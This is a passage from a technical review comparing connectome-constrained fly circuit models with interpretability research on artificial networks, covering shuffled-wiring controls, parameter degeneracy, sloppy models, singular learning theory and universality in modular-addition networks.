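Liu applied all three methods to a model of the mushroom body. The model learned 60 odors one after another, each paired with reward or punishment. Its score was the fraction of odors it still classified correctly at the end, with chance at 0.5. Liu tested 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured parameters.

In real flies, one family of dopamine neurons signals reward and another signals punishment. The two families connect to largely different output neurons. Liu's control mixed the two families' connections. Another control swapped the outputs of Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odors, among their three main subtypes. The table shows the real wiring's score minus the control's.

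| Feature of the wiring | Parameters tuned on the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned separately, within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Outputs of the Kenyon cell subtypes | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The dopamine result is robust. Mixing the families hurt learning by every method, and none of the 200 parameter combinations clearly favored the mixed version.

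The result for the Kenyon cells depends on the α′β′ subtype. Its outputs are less useful for learning in the model than those of the other subtypes, so the real wiring does best when few of the active cells are α′β′. This doesn't affect the control, because its outputs are mixed. Adjusting the model until it learns therefore tends to favor settings with few active α′β′ cells. In the fly, however, α′β′ cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells and are reportedly the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active ones. When the model was restricted to settings that met this condition, the real wiring did worse than the control.

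In more recent imaging, an odor activated about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. The connectome has 917, 1,771 and 2,489 of these cells, respectively, so α′β′ cells make up about 44% of the active cells (275 of 626). When Liu ran the model with α′β′ shares between 34 and 50%, the real wiring learned successfully in only 1 of 120 parameter combinations, with an average score of 0.51. The control with exchanged outputs learned in 34% of the combinations.

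This result more likely reflects an error in the model than an advantage of scrambled wiring in flies, since real flies do learn odors with the wiring they have. The model may lack inhibition that treats the subtypes differently, misrepresent what the α′β′ outputs do, or be tested on a task unlike the conditions in which the cells were imaged. The usual tuning had hidden the problem by choosing settings that the imaging rules out. The −0.09 in the table is also weak evidence about the fly's wiring, because it comes from settings where the model was already learning poorly.

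Liu found the reversal while exploring the data and then confirmed it with new parameter combinations, but only 11 of those both stayed within the measured limit and produced a model that learned well. Measurements to restrict the tuning were available for only one parameter in one circuit, and all of the mushroom body models use simplified neurons.

Liu found that the compass circuit's real wiring could hold a heading in the dark at 42% of the parameter settings, while fully rewired versions could not do so at any of the 400 settings. However, Liu varied only six parameters, each shared by many neurons. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes models in which researchers trained a separate setting for every neuron. With that much freedom, shuffled networks could also hold a heading, though their activity traced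 a distorted loop instead of a ring. The real wiring was more accurate than 24 of 30 controls with the same number of connections per neuron, which was not enough to establish an advantage.

The trained compass models were also extremely sensitive to small changes. When Yad and Nabila changed all the weights by 1%, the typical error rose from about 1° to between 10 and 28°. Models trained on one fly's wiring performed close to chance on another's. They also failed on a second map of the same fly, made from the same images with different synapse-detection software. Readjusting about 30 settings corrected for minor differences in filtering, but changing the synapse detector did about as much lasting damage as changing the fly. A shuffled control that fails in such a model may therefore show only that the model depends on the exact numbers in one reconstruction. Real compasses seem sturdier,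 since recordings show that they drift gradually in darkness.

### Retraining models with the same wiring

Shuffling the wiring tests whether it matters, but models with identical wiring can still differ from one another. For example, T4c cells correctly preferred upward motion in one group of flyvis models and preferred downward motion in another, yet the first group's average error was only 0.019 lower. *From Connectome to Computation*, a thesis on these models, reports that the groups that performed best at the task typically matched experiments. If that held in general, researchers could identify the realistic models without recording from a fly.

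Selecting models by their task error does not seem to be reliable. Karaneen and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained sets of these models under nominally the same conditions and compared them with measured responses in the fly's motion pathway. Task performance stayed similar, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the real neurons, and small changes in the performance measure could reorder the groups. This is not surprising given how close the groups' errors are. Liu's model with the real wiring, trained from scratch, had an error of 5.59. The published models range from 5.13 to 5.74, a spread more than 30 times the gap between the upward and downward groups.

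The experiment by Karaneen and colleagues covers one modeling framework and one pathway, and it casts doubt only on choosing models by their task error. Researchers can still use recordings to rule out wrong models.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested the 50 published flyvis models on new stimuli to see whether they resemble a fly. One was a motionless pattern of repeated light-to-dark gradients, which makes real flies turn as if it were moving. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 models would detect the motion that flies respond to, but only three did so for each of two opposite versions of the pattern, and none did for both. Ordinary image-processing networks that Dhawan trained on the same task, without fly wiring, also failed. On another illusion, in which motion appears to reverse when the contrast flips at every step, both kinds of network detected reversed motion at some speeds. Neither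 illusion could show that the fly wiring makes flyvis work like a fly.

### Searching the fly model for circuits

Researchers who study artificial networks have developed methods for finding the circuit behind a behavior. Dhawan applied several of them to flyvis, which is small enough to check the answers. It has 604 kinds of connection, one for each connected pair of cell types, so Dhawan could ablate every kind in turn and measure the effect:

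effect = (*M* − *M*′) / *M*

where *M* is the intact model's motion signal in the correct direction and *M*′ is the signal after the ablation.

There are at least two ways to ablate a connection. Setting its current to zero removes both the steady level and the changes over time. Replacing the current with its average from other movies removes only the changes. A connection that mainly supplies a constant current could therefore matter a great deal by the first measure and hardly at all by the second.

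Dhawan then tested attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all 604 ablations at once from how the output responds to very small changes. When the estimates and the experiments both replaced the current with the average, their rank correlation was 0.872, where 1 means the same order. When the estimates instead assumed that the current went to zero, while the experiments still used the average, the correlation was 0.126. The choice of ablation affects results in language models too.

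The mismatch did less harm to the search for the most important connections. Given one connection from the true top 20 and one from the rest, the mismatched estimates rank the first higher about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched estimates. But when Dhawan kept only the connections with the largest individual effects and set all the others to zero, it typically took 320 of the 604 to reproduce the model's behavior.

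Searching by cell type gave smaller circuits in only some models. Dhawan started with 21 types (the photoreceptors, the first relay cells behind them, and the motion-detecting T4 and T5 cells) and added the most helpful type at each step. A circuit succeeded if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept roughly the same preferred direction as in the full model and at least half of their selectivity. The search succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models, usually after about seven. Mi1 appeared in all 25 successful circuits, Mi4 in only 17 and Mi9 in 16.

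Models with the same wiring also depended to different degrees on the T4 and T5 cells, the fly's best-known motion detectors. Dhawan silenced these cells and tested each model on eight short clips. This nearly abolished the behavior in 40 of the 50 models, which got at most two clips right, but two models still got six right. A researcher who studied only one of those two might conclude that the cells are dispensable.

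The numbers 25 and 40 have several limitations. The search adds one type at a time, so it can miss a combination that works, and its 25 failures do not prove that no small circuit exists. The criterion for success is also lenient, because it ignores how strongly the cells respond. When Dhawan examined six of the successful circuits and required responses between half and twice the normal size, only two still passed. The silencing experiment removes 8 of the 34 cell types that the decoder reads, so some of the damage may come from the decoder's loss of input. The search also compares each circuit with its own full model rather than with a real fly. Across all 50 full models, 190 of the 400 preferred directions were within 45° of those in real flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance.

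The choice of task and the required accuracy can also change which circuit a search finds, as *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) found for the small walking circuit from the nerve cord simulations. Three of that circuit's 148 neurons are interneurons, and the rest are inputs or motor neurons that the search had to keep. The circuit reproduced the rhythm in all 32 tests with new parameter values, and removing any one of the interneurons destroyed the rhythm. At the strictest tolerance, the researchers found no alternative of the same size. When they doubled the permitted loss of performance, different circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also qualified. When they changed the task instead, the best circuits they found had 155 and 149 neurons and shared only three of the 11 optional neurons that appeared in either.

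## Theory: what wiring fixes and what it leaves open

Models of a crab neural circuit with identical synapses produced different rhythms, and fly vision models with identical wiring came to respond most strongly to opposite directions of motion. A network of one neuron is enough to show the mathematics behind both results.

### One neuron, one connection, two behaviors

A rate network describes each neuron by a single number, its activity, which is roughly how fast it fires. Activity decays unless input sustains it:

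*τ* × rate of change of *x*ᵢ = −*x*ᵢ + *f*(*g*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ + *I*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ))

Here *x*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and *I*ᵢ is input from outside the network. The threshold *h*ᵢ is the input a neuron needs before it responds, the gain *g*ᵢ is how steeply its response rises with input above that threshold, and *τ* is its time constant. The function *f* sets negative values to 0 and caps the rest at 1. A connectome shows which *w*ᵢⱼ are nonzero and roughly how large they are, but it doesn't give *g*, *h* or *τ*.

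Suppose a single neuron excites itself with weight 0.8 and has a threshold of zero. A brief input raises its activity to 0.5 and then stops. Below the cap, the equation becomes

*τ* × rate of change of *x* = −*x* + 0.8*gx* = (0.8*g* − 1)*x*

At a gain of 1, the bracket equals −0.2, so the activity dies away, but five times more slowly than without the connection. At a gain of 1.5, the bracket equals +0.2, so the activity climbs to 1 and stays there. The same wiring diagram therefore fits both a neuron that loses its input and one that holds it indefinitely.

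The threshold matters too. With a gain of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the activity persists only if the input raised it above 0.75. With a threshold of 0.2, it always dies away.

Knowing that the weight is 0.8 still helps. If the threshold is zero and the recorded activity persists, the gain must be above 1.25. Without the weight, we could conclude only that gain times weight is above 1.

Even then, the gain could be 1.3 or 2, and the activity would settle at 1 in both cases. If a temperature change cuts both gains by 30%, they fall to 0.91 and 1.4. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives 0.73 and 1.12, so only the neuron with the higher gain can still hold its input. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) calls this a basic obstacle to controlling such networks, because neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very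 differently to the same disturbance. The crab ganglia in acid may have differed for the same reason.

In larger networks, changing the thresholds alone can greatly change what the network computes. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, gave artificial networks fixed random weights and trained only the biases, which act as thresholds with the sign reversed. They proved that a wide enough network of this kind can almost certainly approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, to any desired accuracy. A very wide random layer will contain, by chance, a small group of units close to the desired network, and very low biases can switch off all the others. They proved that a similar result holds over a limited time for recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another.

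In one experiment, a network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks using the same random weights for every task and a different set of biases for each. It did about as well as fully trained networks on most of the tasks.

If neurons could have any threshold, the wiring of a large enough network would rule out very little. But real neurons have a limited range of thresholds, and the proof requires layers far wider than the experiments needed. How much a connectome determines therefore depends on both the wiring and how far the unmeasured parameters can plausibly vary.

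### How many neurons to record

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how much recording it takes to make up for the missing parameters. They used a "teacher" network to represent the brain and a "student" network to represent a model of it. The student had the same connections as the teacher, but not the same gains, biases and other neuron properties. They adjusted those properties until the student matched the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real connectomes, one of a circuit that controls movement in the fly larva and the other of the adult fly's compass circuit.

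Without recordings, a wiring diagram often doesn't determine the neurons' activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes theoretical work showing that the same connections are compatible with many patterns of activity, and that recording a few neurons can show which pattern is right. Requiring a model to perform a task may not be enough to identify the right pattern, as the fly vision models showed.

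Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance when given recordings from a small number of neurons. The minimum number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns it combines, not on the size of the network. Student networks without the teacher network's connections failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

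A made-up network shows why this could happen. Suppose every neuron's input is a mixture of two shared signals, *u* and *v*, and the connectome gives each neuron's mixture. Neuron A receives *u* + *v*, neuron B receives 2*u* + 2*v*, and neuron C receives *u* − *v*. Measuring the inputs to A and C is enough to calculate both signals, and therefore the inputs to B and every other neuron, however many there are. Without the connectome, nobody would know how the other neurons mix the signals, so nobody could calculate their inputs from these two measurements.

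The choice of neurons also matters, because measuring A and B gives *u* + *v* twice and leaves *u* − *v* unknown. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons to record first to improve the predictions most. In the made-up network, the best neuron to add is one that distinguishes between the possibilities the earlier recordings left open. Real experiments are harder because they usually measure a neuron's output, which also depends on its unknown gain and threshold.

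Brain activity seems to have far fewer dimensions than the brain has neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 dimensions for the worm, hundreds for the zebrafish and, by extrapolation, between 10,000 and a million for the mouse. If the teacher–student result carries over to the worm, recording a few dozen well-chosen neurons might be enough to determine much of what the wiring leaves open. But these estimates rise as researchers record more neurons, and they depend on how varied the animal's behavior and surroundings were during the recording, so a set of neurons that is sufficient for one behavior might not be for another.

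*Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) finds that randomly connected networks can have the same dimensionality as real neural recordings, so low dimensionality is not a sign of special wiring.

In the teacher–student experiments, the student used the right equations and connections. Real connectomes omit some connections, and real neurons do not follow rate equations exactly, so experiments on animals may need more recordings than the theory suggests.

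### Stiff and soft directions

A few recordings can be enough because a network's behavior usually depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and weakly on others. In the toy example from the crab section, a cell works only if *x* and *y* multiply to 12. Raising both by 10% raises the product by 21%, while raising *x* by 10% and dividing *y* by 1.1 leaves the product unchanged. Changing *x* and *y* together is called a stiff direction because it changes the behavior quickly, and changing them in opposite directions is called a soft, or "sloppy", one.

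*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) looked for such directions in 17 published models of cellular processes, such as metabolism and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, the researchers calculated how much the simulated chemical levels changed when the parameters moved slightly from their published values.

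The parameter settings that change the behavior by the same small amount form a stretched ellipsoid around the published values. Its short axes are the stiff directions and its long axes are the soft ones. In all but one of the models, the longest axis was more than 1,000 times as long as the shortest. The lengths in between were spread fairly evenly, with no clear boundary between important and unimportant combinations of parameters. Most of the axes also mixed many parameters, so one could not simply list the important parameters and ignore the rest.

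A model can therefore make precise predictions even when its parameters are poorly known. One of these models describes how cells respond to growth factors. When an earlier study fitted it to 68 data points, each of its 48 parameters remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made a precise prediction about how a protein would respond when one branch of the pathway was blocked. In the toy example, someone who has seen the cell work knows that *xy* = 12 and can predict anything that depends only on the product, without knowing *x* or *y*.

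Measuring the parameters one at a time was much less efficient. To match the precision of the fit, researchers would have had to measure all 24 parameters involved in the prediction to within about 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that single parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 made the prediction nearly useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within about 25%.

Someone with a connectome is in a similar position, with good information about some parameters and almost none about others. This may help explain why a model of the worm built from synapse counts and standard assumptions failed, while a model with the same connections and fitted strengths did well. But Gutenkunst and colleagues studied chemical reactions, and a whole nervous system may not have the same pattern of stiff and soft directions.

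A good fit can also hide a model's mistakes. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that one pathway in a model, with adjusted parameters, may reproduce the effect of two parallel pathways in the real system. In the fitted worm model, chains of synapses may have reproduced the effects of the missing peptides in the same way.

Choosing better experiments does not always solve the problem. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that experiments chosen to complement one another can make details omitted from a model important, so that the model no longer fits. By the same reasoning, the neurons most worth recording according to a connectome-constrained model could be the ones where the electrical synapses it omits matter most. The model's failure to fit would be informative, but the parameters fitted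 to those recordings would be wrong.

### Different weights, same function

The problem in the one-neuron example does not arise in a trained artificial network, because its known weights and biases determine its output. However, many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, so the outputs alone do not determine the weights.

The simplest way to get a different set is to reorder the units. Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two hidden units:

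output = 3 × ReLU(2*x*) + 5 × ReLU(*x* − 1)

ReLU is the common function described earlier that turns negative numbers into zero. Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, changes the order of the sum but not the result. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number also leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a unit has no bias, an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3. If its input is 4, its activation is 8 and it contributes 24 to the output. With weights of 6 and 1, its activation is 24 and it still contributes 24. For negative inputs, both versions contribute nothing. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out that the size of a single weight is therefore not always meaningful by itself. A diagram that drew larger weights as thicker lines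 could look different for two networks that compute the same thing.

Language models have a similar freedom in their attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. A head applies two weight matrices in turn to the information it moves. Only their product affects the output, so different pairs of matrices can produce the same output. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) describes a comparable freedom in the matrices that determine which positions the head draws on.

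These symmetries are a minor obstacle. They don't change the network's behavior on any input. Researchers also know them in advance and can remove many of them by convention, for example by rescaling every ReLU unit so that its input weights have a standard size.

### Degeneracy that depends on the data

Training can produce another kind of degeneracy, which holds only for particular data. Suppose two units, *a* and *b*, always have equal activations on the training data, and the output is 3*a* + *b*. A second network whose output is 4*b* gives the same results on those data. But ablating *a* removes three-quarters of the output in the first network and none in the second. The two networks also give different outputs on any new input for which *a* and *b* differ.

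Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much freedom of this sort a network has. It considers the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and asks how many nearby parameter settings have almost the same loss. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of settings whose loss is within *ε* of the trained network's. As *ε* becomes small, the volume shrinks roughly as

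*V*(*ε*) ∝ *ε*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *λ* is the local learning coefficient. A small *λ* means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the parameters have more freedom.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, *u* and *v*, and a loss of (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the acceptable settings form a strip. If *ε* becomes 100 times smaller, the strip becomes ten times narrower, which means that *λ* is 1/2. If the loss were *u*² + *v*² instead, the acceptable settings would form a disc, the same change in *ε* would make its area 100 times smaller, and *λ* would be 1. Doubling *λ* gives an effective number of parameters, which is one for the strip and two for the disc.

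The theory also predicts which solutions training tends to find. According to *Patterning* (2026), *λ* determines which algorithm an idealized Bayesian learner favors when several have equal loss. Solutions with more freedom have an advantage because they occupy more of the parameter space. Networks trained by ordinary methods may not follow this exactly.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposed using these ideas to make networks easier to interpret. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they argued that weights with no effect on the computation obscure the ones that matter. A description that stays the same when the irrelevant weights vary might show the computation more clearly.

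The theory first had to be adapted, because two networks can have equal loss while making different mistakes. The adapted version replaces the usual loss with the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original network, which is zero only if the two agree on all the data. Functions also count as the same if they are close enough, since a trained network always contains some noise.

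The number of effective parameters depends on how much loss is tolerated. Suppose that changing one weight by *w* produces a loss of 0.01*w*² + *w*⁴. For tolerances well below 0.0001, the first term dominates and the weight counts as one effective parameter. For tolerances well above that, the second term dominates and the weight counts as half a parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question a researcher wants to answer.

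They identified three sources of this freedom. Some activations may be predictable from others in the same layer, as with *a* and *b*. Later layers may ignore certain differences, for example by using only the sum of two units. Several ReLU units may also switch on and off for exactly the same inputs. These units then behave like a single linear step, and one can mix their weights. The researchers did not expect the list to be complete.

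The first test had mixed results. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) re-expressed each layer's activations as a new set of features, chosen to discard directions that did not vary or did not affect the next layer. In a small image classifier, keeping only 25 connections between each pair of layers preserved nearly all of the accuracy. The method also isolated one feature that separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set this feature to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of it.

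On GPT-2 small, an early language model, the method did not help much. Most features were hard to interpret, and the connections between them remained fairly dense. The method did about as well as principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models have more features than that, removing irrelevant directions would not be enough to separate the features.

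Later work has mostly used the geometry as a measuring tool. Ji and colleagues tested whether it identifies the parts of a network that matter. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, chooses the closing bracket that matches the most recent open one. They first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components by intervening on them, then separately measured how tightly the predictions constrained each component's parameters.

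In the finished model, ranking the components by an estimate of *λ* correlated at 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of ablation. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. They also tracked a simpler measure during training, which was how sharply the model's predictions respond to a component's parameters. Changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, but 0.50 with those of a typical component, so most of the agreement reflected a trend across the whole model.

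Ji and colleagues found no gap between constrained and free directions, so the number they counted as constrained kept rising as they lowered the cutoff. Gutenkunst and colleagues found much the same thing in models of cells. In both cases, researchers who want to discard the unimportant directions have to choose the cutoff themselves.

### What knowing every weight settles

Researchers who have all of a neural network's weights can run it once to see what it will do on a given input or after a given ablation. Other weights would produce the same outputs, but that doesn't affect prediction, because researchers have the network's actual weights. A connectome, by contrast, doesn't specify whether a self-exciting neuron has a gain of 1 or 1.5.

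But running a network shows its output for only one input at a time. To support a claim about all inputs, such as that a language model never produces a certain kind of answer, people need either a proof or a summary of the computation that they can trust on untested inputs.

The weights do not determine what that summary should be. Someone has to decide which inputs it covers, how large an error is acceptable, and whether to describe single units, groups of units or new features made by combining them. In the example, a summary that treats *a* and *b* as one variable is exact on the training data but may be wrong on other inputs. Even after these choices, more than one explanation may fit the same fixed network.

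More measurement could resolve the uncertainty about the neuron's gain. But nothing inside the artificial network remains to be measured, so we need another criterion, such as simplicity or accuracy on new inputs, to choose between summaries that fit equally well.

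## Training the same artificial network many times

Artificial networks allow a more controlled comparison than crabs do. Researchers can give several networks the same architecture, task and training data, vary only the random initial weights, and see whether they all develop the same mechanism. The retrained fly vision models were an experiment of this kind, but a connectome fixed their wiring, whereas training sets all the weights in the networks below.

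According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If this is true, what researchers learn from small networks should carry over to large ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits appear in every network trained in a similar way. Under weak universality, the networks follow common principles, but each implements them in a partly arbitrary way.

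### Adding numbers on a circle

Many tests of the hypothesis use modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 5 = 3.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to add numbers modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

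The researchers then worked out how the network adds. It represents each number as an angle. With a modulus of 12, each step could be 30°, which puts 10 at *A* = 300° and 5 at *B* = 150°. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two identities:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 10 and 5, these give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. That is an angle of 90°, the position of the number 3. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this position. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbors, 2 and 4, score 0.87, which leaves only a small margin.

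A second set of angles separates the correct answer more clearly from the others. If each step is 150° instead of 30°, then 2 and 4 lie 150° from the correct answer and score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. The frequency of a set is the number of full turns its numbers make around the circle, which is 1 for the first set and 5 for the second. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these from its outputs destroyed its performance, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

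Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starts. All four used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. No frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. Removing frequency 14 would damage the first network and probably have no effect on the others.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and reported a different one in very similar networks. They used a modulus of 59 and compared ordinary transformers with versions whose attention was constant. Ordinary attention can multiply two quantities, which the identities require. With constant attention, the network can only add the positions of the two numbers before passing the sum to its ReLU units.

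The alternative algorithm, the pizza, uses the midpoint between the two positions. In the example with a modulus of 12, the midpoint of 10 and 5 lies at 225° from the center of the circle. The numbers 1 and 2 also add to 3, and their midpoint lies at 45°, on the same line through the center but on the opposite side. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The network has to treat opposite sides of the center alike, so it needs an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

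Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cause trouble. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The pizza's score for an answer at angle *C* reflects this weakness:

score = |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

The clock's score has the same formula, except that it lacks the first factor. That factor is 0.97 for the numbers 1 and 2 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5, so a pizza network favors the correct answer less strongly when the two numbers are far apart.

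Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Using three circles instead of one raised the network's accuracy from 32.8% to 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

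As the researchers gradually restored ordinary attention, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, and some networks may have used both algorithms at once. Many used neither in a recognizable form. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

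### Permutations and other groups

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on a wider family of tasks, in which a network learns to combine two operations from a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, and so does modular addition. The researchers concluded that their networks represent each operation as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with each possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the method is the same as the clock.

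A group can have several suitable sets of matrices, much as modular addition has several frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts each, and found the same general method throughout. But when they trained 50 networks to combine reorderings of five objects, the networks differed in which sets of matrices they used and how many. Most used two sets, some used more, and one available set never appeared. They took the shared method as evidence for weak universality and the differences as evidence against strong universality.

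Even the common method is in dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2024 Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the operations into subsets. Yet Chughtai and colleagues had seemingly good evidence for the matrix method. In their main network, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the outputs, and ablating the parts it relied on severely damaged performance.

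### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and other reported solutions to modular addition are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions for recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 and 5 can be added with a modulus of 12 by using their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Dividing them by 3 leaves 1 and 2, which add up to 0 with a modulus of 3. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The answer is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

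A frequency can give much the same information as a remainder. Modulo 12, each step at frequency 4 is 120°, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 all land on the same point, and the angle gives the remainder after division by 3. With prime moduli such as 59 and 113, numbers don't land on exactly the same point, but at each frequency some still lie close together. In the proposed algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to one such cluster, and several frequencies together identify one number.

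McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers and several architectures. They could generally replace each first-layer neuron's input with a sum of two waves, one for each number being added, without losing accuracy. The particular frequencies matter less than they seem to, because with a prime modulus, relabeling the numbers turns any frequency into any other. For example, a network with frequency 14 places 1 where a network with frequency 1 places 14. After relabeling, neurons from clock, pizza and simpler networks looked alike.

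The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The experimental results matched this prediction except in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable table of number positions, which learned every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or a table changes this.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared groups of neurons instead of single ones. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's combined inputs form across all pairs of numbers. Clock and pizza networks, including one of each published by Zhong and colleagues, formed nearly the same flat disc. Networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The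 disc is a flattened version of that torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The networks share a first-layer shape, but Zhong and colleagues had measured a difference in the networks' outputs. They tested how much the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, using a scale where values near 1 mean that it does not. Their clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. McCracken and colleagues also found that later layers of deeper transformers contain waves in *a* + *b*, the quantity that the clock computes.

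*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the same measure to networks that add with a modulus of 31, which all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well within the clock's range. But a high score does not confirm the clock's individual steps, because a torus network should also score highly, since its activity hardly depends on the distance either. A close fit is also weak evidence, because formulas designed for the clock accounted for 81% of the variation in artificial pizza data, and formulas designed for the pizza accounted for the same share in artificial clock data.

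Some networks learn every available frequency, so the set they learn is no longer arbitrary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports networks with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23 in which each neuron had one frequency and the neurons together covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the same in a network with 1,024 neurons and a modulus of 15, with each frequency about equally common. If every frequency is present, networks from different random starts have the same list, which is close to strong universality. The shape of the waves can still vary between architectures. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes simple ReLU networks whose weights form square waves instead of smooth ones, although they appear to use the same algorithm at every modulus they learned.

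### Comparing 3,400 recurrent networks

Modular addition is unusual because people can write down its solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared networks without first working out their algorithms. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks that neuroscientists use to study brain circuits. The tasks were to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a wave of a requested frequency, and track a position from speed and direction. For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starts until all of them reached the same level of error.

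They then measured how much the networks differed in three ways. For behavior, they made the trials or the delay twice as long as in training and measured the spread of the errors. For dynamics, they compared how each network's activity changes from one moment to the next, ignoring rotations and reflections. For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' connections after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. They repeated these comparisons while varying the task and the training:

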